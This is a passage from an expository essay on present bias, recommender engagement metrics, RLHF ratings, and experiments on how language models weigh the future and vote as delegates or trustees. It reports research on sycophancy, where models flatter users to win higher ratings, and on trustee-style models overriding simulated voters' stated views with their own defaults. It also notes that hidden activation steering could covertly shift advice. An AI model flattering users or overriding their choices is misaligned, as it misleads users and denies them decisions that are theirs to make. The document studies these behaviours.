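Another approach tries to make people's future selves feel more real to them. In *Future You*, a study with 344 participants, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) had young adults chat with a language model that played them at age 60. The software based the character on what each person had told it about their life and goals, and showed an artificially aged photograph of them. Afterwards, those who had talked to their future self reported less anxiety and a stronger sense of connection with that future self.

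The researchers measured these feelings around a single short session and did not follow people for months to see whether they saved more or smoked less. The phone experiment is a reason for caution about assuming they would. Behaviour changed a good deal in that experiment while most feelings hardly changed, so changes in feelings are a poor measure of changes in behaviour.

Feeling more connected to one's 60-year-old self might also do little for present bias. It could lead someone who cares too little about old age to make better plans, such as opening a pension. But the dental patient already had a good plan for avoiding a toothache that was only months away, and cancelled because the discomfort of the appointment was due that morning.

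## What does a system learn from the choices and ratings of present-biased users?

Software that learned only from what the dental patient did on the day would infer that the patient prefers toothache to treatment. Much of what recommenders and chat assistants learn about people comes from similar evidence. Recommenders learn from what people click on and keep watching, and developers train chat models partly on ratings that people give as soon as they have read an answer. Both kinds of data record people's immediate reactions but not what happens afterwards.

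### Clicks, watch time and ratings

A recommender predicts how a user will react to each post or video it could show, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring items first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including replying, retweeting, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Companies also run A/B tests, showing two versions of a service to randomly chosen groups of users, and often keep the version that produces more activity.

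A system that learns what users want from their engagement treats engagement as a revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who cares only about the guest's happiness can still get this wrong. So could a browser plugin written purely to help users, if engagement were its only data.

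To train a chat model, developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the widely used Bradley-Terry form, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. The developers then adjust the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

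Suppose many dental patients ask a chatbot on the morning of their appointment whether they could put it off for a month. If 70 percent prefer an answer saying that a month won't matter over one urging them to go, the reassuring answer scores 0.85 higher, and training makes such answers more common. The score doesn't account for the toothache that comes months later.

Developers also hire people to rate answers to other people's questions. A hired rater judging advice about a user's dentist appointment doesn't have to go to it, and so has no reason to be present-biased about it, but also never hears about the user's later toothache. Some developers rely less on ratings and train models to follow written principles. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this method still generally involves judging each answer in isolation.

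### Longer sessions, smaller gains

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. The user looks at one item after another. After each item, an impulsive system takes control with probability p and moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, a reflective system decides whether to stay. An item is worth v on average to the reflective system until it has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. The time spent on each item would be worth W elsewhere.

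The reflective system wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive system then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W. So the formulas are:

- Expected gain from a visit: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- Expected length of a visit: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective system also decides whether to visit, and stays away if it expects a loss. The results below use v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

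| p | Items per visit | Gain per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because the user stays away | 0 (a visit would lose 4) |

If a platform made its content steadily harder to stop watching, sessions would lengthen from 10 items to 15, and then the user would quit the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if nothing else changes, the longest sessions a user will accept always bring the user no gain.

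The platform can't detect the problem from session length, because better content lengthens sessions too. If p stays at 0.5 but the content holds the reflective system's interest for 13 items instead of 10, sessions also last 14 items, and the user gains 5.5 from each instead of 1.

Making content less tempting doesn't always help users, because content that is hard to stop watching is often also more enjoyable. Suppose v is 1.5 at p = 0 and rises by 0.4 for each unit of p. The user then gains most at p = 0.5, where a visit is worth 6 units, compared with 5 for content with no pull. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.9, where they last nearly 19 items and the gain is again zero.

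Engagement can be a poor measure of benefit even when users have no impulsive system. Someone who wants to mend a tap might watch two good videos worth 3 units each, or a padded series of ten worth 1.2 each. If W, the value of spending the time on something else, is 1 unit per video, they gain a net 4 units from the short set and 2 from the long one, but the long one produces five times the engagement. Long sessions that bring little benefit are therefore weak evidence of present bias.

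The user in this model is sophisticated, because the reflective system correctly predicts what the impulsive one will do. A naive user who expected p to be 0.8 when it was 0.9 would visit expecting to gain 1 unit, but would stay for 19 items and lose 4 units. If the user never learned from this, the platform would record its longest sessions yet and no sign of anyone quitting.

The same formulas show why a remedy that helps some users can harm others. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a reminder to take a break, which has no value, no pull, and no effect on how much more the reflective system wants. The gain per visit rises from 1 to about 1.3 for the user with p = 0.8, but falls from 4 to about 3.1 for the user with p = 0.5, because the reminders mostly interrupt viewing that this user wanted.

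The model is theoretical, and these numbers are illustrations. The trials of phone limits described earlier suggest that many people have something like the impulsive system, but the trials do not estimate p for any platform.

### What a cancellation reveals

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan assume that only the reflective system's preferences count. Software with only behavioural data would have to infer which actions express what a person wants and which are lapses.

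Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what someone wants from what they do. The usual methods assume that people choose the best option, apart from random mistakes, and that worse mistakes are rarer. But present bias causes systematic mistakes. If a patient cancels five appointments in a row, software built on this assumption assigns a higher probability after each cancellation to the patient disliking treatment more than toothache.

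In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to solve this by including biases such as hyperbolic discounting in the software's model of a person. Their approach uses Bayesian inference to estimate the person's preferences and biases together (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*).

A simple version for the dental patient might compare three explanations. The percentages are invented.

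| Explanation | Chance of booking | Chance of cancelling after booking | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the treatment, but is present-biased | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Underestimated the discomfort when booking, and remembers it on the day | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Never thought the treatment worthwhile | 10% | 90% | 9% |

If all three explanations start out equally likely, a booking followed by a cancellation reduces the probability that the patient simply dislikes dentists to about 5 percent and leaves the other two at about 47 percent each. The software still can't distinguish present bias from underestimating the discomfort, and the two call for opposite advice. A present-biased patient would be better off going, while one who underestimated the discomfort may be right to stay at home.

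More observations would help a little. A patient who has already had the same treatment twice and keeps booking and cancelling it is less likely to be misjudging the discomfort. But this assumes that people remember what the treatment was like. Someone whose memory of the drill fades within a month would book and cancel in the same way.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. So even a complete record of the patient's behaviour would be compatible with all of these explanations:

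- The patient wants nothing at all, and books and cancels mechanically.
- The patient wants to book and then cancel, for its own sake, and does so perfectly rationally.
- The patient hates both booking and cancelling, and always does whatever they like least.

All three explanations are absurd, and people usually exclude absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for any of the three needs little more than a description of what the patient does, so they are among the simplest explanations available. A realistic account of human wants and weaknesses needs a longer program. Each realistic account also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the patient wants the opposite and plans perversely. This part of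 the argument is less formal than the rest because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

Software could still learn what a biased person wants despite this result, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it would need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which no amount of observation can supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman rely on such assumptions when they specify which biases a person might have.

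The designers of an advisory system must therefore supply part of the judgement that the cancellation was the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel reached a similar conclusion about economists. Even a patient's admission of a lapse is evidence only if the system assumes it is sincere.

### Asking people what they want to see

Platforms can also ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter showed people with the tweets those people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each user's browser collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

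Users rated the engagement-based selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, and for political tweets they rated it 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform, which was the measure it was built on.

The tweets it selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side. Readers said these tweets made them feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. People seem to get some benefit from an engaging feed, even if it isn't what they would ask for.

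The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much the person had said they wanted them, and kept the top ten. This selection contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and fewer strongly partisan tweets, than the engagement-based one. But it was also more one-sided, because nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own side may be partly a considered preference, so asking people what they want will not remove it.

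Nobody used the re-ranked feed. It scored higher on stated preferences because the researchers built it from the highest-rated tweets, so the study can't show whether people would be more satisfied with such a feed after a month. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

They answered a question about their future use of Twitter but chose what to click in the moment, which is a reason to expect less present bias in their answers than in their clicks. This doesn't show that present bias explains the gap between the two, since someone may linger on an infuriating tweet only because it takes a while to understand.

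Survey answers are also scarce. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan say that platforms collect orders of magnitude more data on behaviour, and suggest using surveys to check when engagement is a good guide. A platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the earlier example, a user wanted 10 items but watched 14, which implies that p is 0.8. But reducing unwanted viewing would be a poor goal in itself, because a user who never visits has no unwanted viewing.

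#### Teaching the algorithm

Users can try to correct a recommender themselves by ignoring what they don't want to see again. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculated how much foresight this takes. In his model, the user's reflective system decides whether to start watching something, and the user's impulsive system decides how long to keep watching. The recommender maximises total viewing time.

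Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a useful one for four. The algorithm gets more watch time from useful videos only if the person refuses more than 60 percent of the tempting ones, which brings the average for tempting videos below four minutes. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that steering the algorithm this way is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Others do better by giving in, and the algorithm keeps recommending what tempts them.

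Steering the algorithm can require a long horizon. It is harder when many other users really do prefer the tempting videos, because the algorithm is then more likely to classify a newcomer as one of them. A signal that takes a little effort to send shortens the required horizon considerably. For example, users could press a button whose only effect is to show that they don't want this kind of video, so they wouldn't have to stop watching to show it.

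This mathematical result still needs to be tested with real users. It also assumes a reflective system that is fully rational and discounts the future at a constant rate. Refusing a video today to get better recommendations next week means giving up an immediate reward for a delayed one, so a present-biased person would probably find this kind of steering harder than the model implies.

### Agreeable answers

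Chat models learn from people's opinions as well as their behaviour, but people who judge answers right after reading them can prefer the one that serves them worse. The best evidence for this concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 chat models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. Of these prompts, 2,000 were posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them.

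The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, and the effects were larger. These effects did not depend on whether the reply had a warm or a neutral tone, or on whether participants believed a person had written it.

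*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on what people thought of the chatbots. In the live conversations, people rated the sycophantic version's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 percent more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They described the sycophantic and critical versions as objective and fair about equally often. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would make it more sycophantic, and counting returning users would give them no reason to correct it.

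However, the comparison in the live experiment was extreme, because the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People could be expected to prefer a chatbot that took their side to one that condemned them, so the result doesn't show that they would prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

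It is easier to tell whether the sycophantic answers served people worse in the imagined conflicts, because other readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. For the real conflicts, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations and heard only one side, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after the conversation and did not follow up to see whether any relationship suffered.

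Like dental treatment, an apology is unpleasant on the day and brings its benefits later. A present-biased person would have reason to like a chatbot that excuses them from apologizing. But people may also just enjoy hearing that they are right. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let people choose a week ahead which chatbot they will talk to, or ask them to rate the same conversation again a month later. If present bias contributes to the preference, people should favor the critical chatbot more in both tests than they do on the day.

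### What the argument about alignment myopia adds

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google Research and Google DeepMind think sycophancy is one case of a wider problem they call alignment myopia, a narrow focus on what users prefer now with too little attention to longer-term consequences. Ratings readily capture relief, speed and confidence, which people feel at once, but reveal little about whether months of use leave someone less skilled, lonelier or more dependent. Effects too small to notice in one conversation could build up in a person over hundreds of them, and then across a society where millions use the same systems.

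The paper lists many such harms, and the evidence for them varies greatly. The last column of this table follows Denton and colleagues' descriptions of the research they cite.

| Possible long-run cost | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals lose expertise | A year-long study of AI use among cancer specialists | Measured |
| Students learn less when they use AI without structured support | Several studies of students | Measured |
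| Different people's ideas become more alike | Several studies of creative work and brainstorming | Measured |
| People become less willing to repair conflicts | The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues | Measured, but only as intentions right after a conversation |
| People become lonelier and withdraw from others | Studies that point in both directions, since AI companions relieve loneliness for some users | Measured, with mixed results |
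| People's emotional expression becomes flatter | No study | Conjectured |
| Society adds less to its shared knowledge | Speculation by researchers that people who learn less also contribute less | Conjectured |
| Collective memory changes as people ask chatbots about the past instead of each other | Warnings from researchers | Conjectured |
| Norms of give and take weaken, as does mutual support in a crisis | Reasoning from effects on individuals | Conjectured |

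The measured harms are mostly to individuals, while claims about harm to whole societies are largely extrapolation. Those claims deserve much less confidence than the finding about cancer specialists. The lack of measurements doesn't make them wrong, since nobody could yet have measured how a decade of chatbot use affects collective memory.

Evidence of harm also doesn't show that short-term ratings caused it. A specialist who lets software do part of the job will lose practice however its developers trained it. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one of many causes, and that a change in someone's life is hard to trace to a particular behaviour of a model. Sycophancy has the clearest link to training, because the same answers that made people less willing to make amends also earned higher ratings.

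The paper cites the history of recommender systems as a warning. Platforms noticed years ago that clicks were a poor guide to what users wanted in the long run. Many began to optimise for "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back.

In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, that can achieve little. A platform that tracks returning users will detect a problem when p reaches 0.9, because sophisticated users quit. At p = 0.8 they still return for a gain of 1 unit when they could have had 4, so the platform will detect nothing. Naive users may keep returning even at 0.9.

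Denton, Davani and colleagues would prefer developers to measure what happens to people over weeks, months and years, and to use the results in training and testing models. They ask developers to state whose welfare a system is meant to serve and over what period, but they do not want to replace users' immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of what is good for them. Diary studies and surveys that follow the same people over time can supply some of the evidence, but they are slow, hard to run on a large scale, and generally produce results after developers have built the model.

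Later ratings would also be distorted. A chatbot that asked the dental patient for feedback three months afterwards would learn about the toothache, but the patient would be inclined to favour the treatment because it would be over by then.

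## How do language models weigh the future when they advise or decide for people?

An assistant that tells a patient to keep a dental appointment they are tempted to skip gives the later toothache more weight than the patient does that morning. If the designers didn't choose that weight, it comes from the model's training. Researchers have begun to measure how language models weigh the future, mostly by asking them the same questions about money that economists ask people.

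### More patient than people about money

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025) asked seven language models what payment in one year, and what payment in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. They tested five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, asked each one 100 times, and compared the median answers with those of people in 53 countries.

The two answers are enough to calculate β and δ. If $X in one year and $Y in ten years are each worth $100 now, then 100 = β × δ × X and 100 = β × δ^10 × Y. Dividing one equation by the other gives δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), and β follows. Applied to the median answers, the formulas give these values:

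| | As good as $100 now, in one year | In ten years | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven models | $105 | $259 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| All 53 countries and seven models together | $200 | $1,000 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The second row is close to a typical country's answer, since only seven of the 60 entries are models. It shows a strong present bias, while the models show none. People's answers change too little with the length of a delay, which lowers β. Software is less prone to this arithmetic error, which probably explains some of the difference. The models' $259 is what $100 grows to in ten years at 10 percent interest, so at least one of them probably reproduced a compound interest calculation.

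Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok conclude that the models had a higher β and δ than almost every country. They also report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean that money is worth more the later it arrives, and they take this as a sign of poor reasoning. But a δ above 1 is hard to reconcile with their own data. No model's median answer was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten years, and even those two figures give a δ of only 0.97.

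A later study also found that models were more patient than people, though by a different amount. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Qwen3, Claude and Gemini a standard 27-question test of discounting. The discount rate k in the hyperbolic formula was about 0.013 per day for people and a third to an eighth of that for the models. At the human rate, $100 in two months is worth about $56 now, compared with about $91 at the rate of the most patient models.

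Even those models look less patient than the seven in the earlier study. Their k would make $100 in a year worth about $63 today, whereas an answer of $105 in the earlier study makes it worth $95. The models and questions differed, so the figures need not match, but the gap is wide enough to make it risky to generalise about how patient language models are. Asking the models to reason step by step did not have a consistent effect either, as it made a small Qwen3 model favour the present more and a larger one favour it less.

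A model's patience about money is also weak evidence of how it would advise the dental patient, for the same reasons that money is a poor test of how people weigh the future. None of these tests included questions about pain or tedious work.

### Choosing on a user's behalf

Most of these questions ask what the model itself would prefer, even though it will never spend the money. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) instead told each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of them, and calculated the annual interest rate that best matched the model's choices. A model that chooses $100 now over $105 in a year, but waits for anything more, has an implied rate of about 5 percent.

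The February 2026 version of the paper covers models released up to November 2025. Newer models generally chose more consistently. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, was more consistent and more patient than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the one-year choices. Giving the user one of 36 names made little difference.

When Fish and colleagues stated the interest rate that the user wanted applied, most recent models applied it accurately. A model can therefore replace its usual rate with one the user supplies, although few people could say what their own rate is. Without that instruction, the model had no information about the user and still had to choose, so it would have given the same advice to someone with rent due tomorrow as to someone with savings.

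The one-year questions also stopped at $120. Hardisty and Weber's participants, who valued $250 now as much as $337.50 in a year, would have taken the $100 now every time. The test is therefore good at distinguishing between patient advisers, but it couldn't distinguish a typical person from someone far more impatient.

### Whether the choices form a pattern

An interest rate or a value of k is a useful summary only if the choices are orderly, and other tests have given mixed results on whether they are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models $1,000 now or between half and 30 times as much after a delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which used sums of up to about $85, found no orderly pattern in most of its models, including several reasoning models. Their chance of choosing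 the later payment did not rise with the size of the premium and fall with the length of the wait, as it should.

Even a hyperbolic curve doesn't prove present bias, because Enke and colleagues got the same shape from people who were valuing shrinking sums with no delay. *Utility Engineering* also always made the earlier payment immediate. To isolate the effect of "now", researchers would have to add a front-end delay to both payments, or ask a chatbot about the same dental appointment a month ahead and again on the morning of the appointment. If the advice changed from "book it" to "it can wait", the model would be reproducing the patient's reversal.

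An adviser also needs to notice whether a later benefit will arrive in time to be useful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, adding a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model they focused on, picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on which option was listed first.

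They gave the same test to 29 other models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time, though the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines. The test shows that GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of the studies described here, can respect a deadline, but it doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to the future when both payments would arrive in time.

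### Telling a model to be patient

If models have no fixed patience, a user might tell them how patient to be. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such instructions work, using a list of choices adapted from one that economists use with people. Each of the eight questions offered either 20 cents in four weeks or a sum in one week. The earlier sum started at 20 cents and fell by a cent with each question, down to 13. The model had to name the first question at which it would wait for the later payment.

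The answer gives a discount factor for the extra three weeks. A model that first chooses to wait when the earlier payment is 19 cents has a factor of 19/20, or 0.95. Because neither payment is immediate, the test measures patience and can't detect present bias.

The researchers gave the test to 12 models, two each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. They told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. They define "manipulability" as the average discount factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. It could be at most 0.33, the gap between factors of 0.95 and 0.62.

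Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close to the maximum. When told to think of the future, GPT-4o discounted it more steeply instead of less. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer whatever the instruction, and a small Llama model gave scattered answers even to the same question.

The two responsive models also adapted to some descriptions of the person choosing. Their choices were more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in the middle of a national disaster, when it makes sense to want money sooner. But no model's answers depended on whether the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States, and answers varied little between other human identities. Mazyaki and colleagues regard this as a failure to personalise. It could equally be a virtue, because an adviser that guessed a person's patience from their country would often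 be wrong.

The test is too coarse to reveal much about the more patient models, because a model that required 5 percent interest a year would switch at 19 cents, and so would one that required 100 percent. The models also had to reply with a single number, which may have disadvantaged those that don't reason before answering. All 12 have since been superseded. Later models applied a stated interest rate accurately, which suggests that newer ones follow instructions about time better, at least when the instructions are precise.

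When the researchers asked DeepSeek's model how it had reached one of its answers, it replied that it had no preferences of its own and had relied on a model of common human decision-making. Such explanations are not reliable evidence of how a language model produced its answer. If this one is accurate, though, a user who asked for advice would receive an estimate of what most people would do, which would reflect their impatience.

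### Changing the advice from inside the model

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, shifted Qwen3-32B's advice without changing the wording of the question. Instead of adding instructions to the text that the model reads, they altered its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

Mráz and Shenk started with 400 questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning an initiative, one answer was about what the team could deliver in 30 days and the other about where it wanted to be in ten years. They averaged the model's activations over all the long-term answers and subtracted the average for the short-term ones, which gave them a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes a reply shifts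 the reply toward the long term, and subtracting it shifts the reply toward the short term.

They then asked, as a user might, whether to take one sum now or another after a delay. The 768 versions of the question covered delays from an hour to ten years and later sums from one to 100 times the earlier one. These are the results for the strongest push, at one of the model's middle layers:

| Push | Share of answers recommending the later sum | Later sum needed to match $100 now, averaged over all delays |
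|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | 36% | $834 |
| None | 55% | $267 |
| Toward the long term | 80% | $112 |

The effect was greatest for long delays. When the later payment was ten years away, the model that had been pushed toward the short term always recommended the immediate money, even if the later sum was 100 times as large. Pushes of the same size in random directions had smaller, inconsistent effects, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model.

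The experiment shows that the patience of a model's advice can change while the user's question and circumstances stay the same. Anyone who controls the model could make that change, and a user reading a brief recommendation would have no way to detect it. Mráz and Shenk warn that a malicious operator could exploit this. The result doesn't mean that the advice drifts from day to day. No user could cause such a change by accident, and the strongest pushes to the model's activations were very large, up to 70 percent of the activations' normal size.

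The direction may also represent more than time preference. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and less urgent than short-term ones, so the push may also change the general style of the advice. When the model planned trips, a moderate push toward the long term helped it pass more common-sense checks, but a push toward the short term and the strongest push toward the long term each made its plans worse. A developer therefore can't assume that adjusting a model's patience won't affect its other behavior.

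The experiment used one model with its reasoning mode switched off, and did not compare the push with asking the model for more patient advice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a similar method on the smaller Qwen3-4B and raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. The two papers share an author and a family of models, so the second result extends the evidence only modestly.

### Voting as a delegate or a trustee

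Theories of political representation distinguish delegates, who act on the preferences people express, from trustees, who act on their own judgement of people's interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would betray them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in each role.

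Researchers used GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans with varied incomes, backgrounds and politics. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, then voted on behalf of these people on ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. The researchers worded each issue in two opposite ways. They also recorded each model's default, which is how it voted when asked for its own view without a biography.

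As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed. The researchers combined the scores in two ways and cast the vote for the outcome with the higher total:

- By period: the model scored six five-year periods covering 30 years, and each period's score counted α times as much as the one before. An α of 1 weights all 30 years equally. At 0.5, the last period counts for only 3 percent as much as the first.
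- Short against long term: the model gave one score for each, and the total was α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score. Here an α of 0 counts only the long term.

A high α therefore favours the long term in the first method and the short term in the second. The trustee results below are averaged over both methods, using weights that favour the long term.

On contested issues, the long-term trustee voted with the model's own default much more often than the delegate did:

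| Model | Delegate votes matching the default | Trustee votes matching the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the four models, support for increasing immigration rose from 59 percent to 92 percent. With the opposite wording, opposition to limiting immigration also rose, from about 70 to 88 percent, although GPT-4o mini moved slightly the other way.

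The defaults leaned liberal, so the trustee's votes differed most from conservatives' expected votes. Votes cast for Republicans matched the default 19 percent of the time under the delegate and 62 percent under the trustee. For Democrats, the match rate fell slightly, from 92 to 86 percent. Votes cast for people earning under $50,000 also shifted much more than votes cast for people earning over $100,000.

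#### How much of the shift comes from time

When Claude acts as a trustee, it can overrule a person for different reasons, and one is the weight it gives to their future. Maria, an imaginary voter, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored the policy's passing at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, and its failing at 75 and 50. Passing has the higher weighted total only if the long term gets more than half the weight.

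Margaret is a conservative in poor health. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it scored her outcomes at 85 and 90 with the pension and 50 and 40 without it. Both scores are higher with the pension, so the trustee votes for it whatever weight (α) it puts on the future. Its vote differs from her predicted view because the model was asked what would benefit Margaret instead of what she believes.

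The comparison between delegate and trustee combines both kinds of change. Fulay and colleagues found that giving the long term more weight moved votes closer to the default, so time accounts for part of the shift. One likely reason is that a biography contains some information about a person's bills next year but very little about their life in 25 years, so the further ahead a model has to score, the more it must rely on its general opinion of the policy.

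A delegate's vote also differs from cancelling the dentist on the day, because Margaret's belief in self-reliance may be a settled conviction about how a country should work. People often vote for what they think is right even when it leaves them somewhat worse off. A trustee that counts only her own welfare leaves out such convictions, however much weight it gives to her future.

#### Simulated voters and settled questions

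No real person took part, so the experiment can't show whether the delegate predicted votes correctly or whether the trustee's choices would have made anyone better off. The same model supplied both the default opinion and the estimates of each voter's welfare. If the model was wrong about the effects of a higher minimum wage, the scores would contain the same error, and looking further ahead would not correct it.

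Some of the scores were also unstable. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to raise tariffs on behalf of 97 percent of the voters, but also voted to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Claude Haiku voted to ban genetically modified food on behalf of 86 percent of the voters, but also voted to allow it on behalf of everyone. The weaker models seem to have voted for whatever policy they were asked about. The two larger models differed more between the delegate and trustee roles than the smaller models from the same companies, but four models are too few to predict how newer ones would behave.

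The best argument for the trustee comes from the questions on which experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent under the delegate to nearly 100 percent under the trustee, and Claude Sonnet's agreement with experts across all five topics rose by 17 percentage points. Claude Haiku's rose by only 4 points, and GPT-4o mini's fell. For Republican voters, agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent.

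However, the models' defaults on these questions nearly always matched the expert view. A trustee would therefore have moved toward the experts whether it judged each voter's interests well or merely repeated its default. To tell which it did, researchers would need questions on which the model's default is wrong.

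## Should an advisory system correct for present bias or serve what users ask for?

Suppose a dental patient asks a chat assistant to cancel an appointment on the morning it is due. An assistant acting as a delegate would cancel it, while one acting as a trustee might argue, stall or refuse because the toothache will be worse than the treatment. When the harm falls only on the user, the assistant should probably inform the patient, ask a question, give its opinion, and then cancel if the patient still wants to. It should do more if the user asked it to in advance, or if the choice harms somebody else.

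### The case for correcting

An assistant can't avoid influencing people. When someone is deciding whether to see a dentist, mentioning the drill before the toothache favours staying at home, and the reverse order favours going. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research in which the wording of a question changed what people said they wanted. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die. Designers who say they leave users alone still choose an order and a wording, so they might as well choose ones that help users.

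Some influence is unavoidable, but deliberately steering people toward one option is different. A receptionist has to use some tone of voice, but she doesn't have to choose the one that will persuade the patient to have treatment. An assistant could give both sides equal space, or vary their order at random so that it doesn't push everyone the same way. Designers are responsible for how they present a choice, but that responsibility doesn't oblige them to favour the long-term option.

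Many users also want help with their long-run plans. Most people in the phone experiment kept limits on their own apps, but many did not want to change how much they used their phones. This supports offering correction to people who ask for it much more strongly than applying it to everybody.

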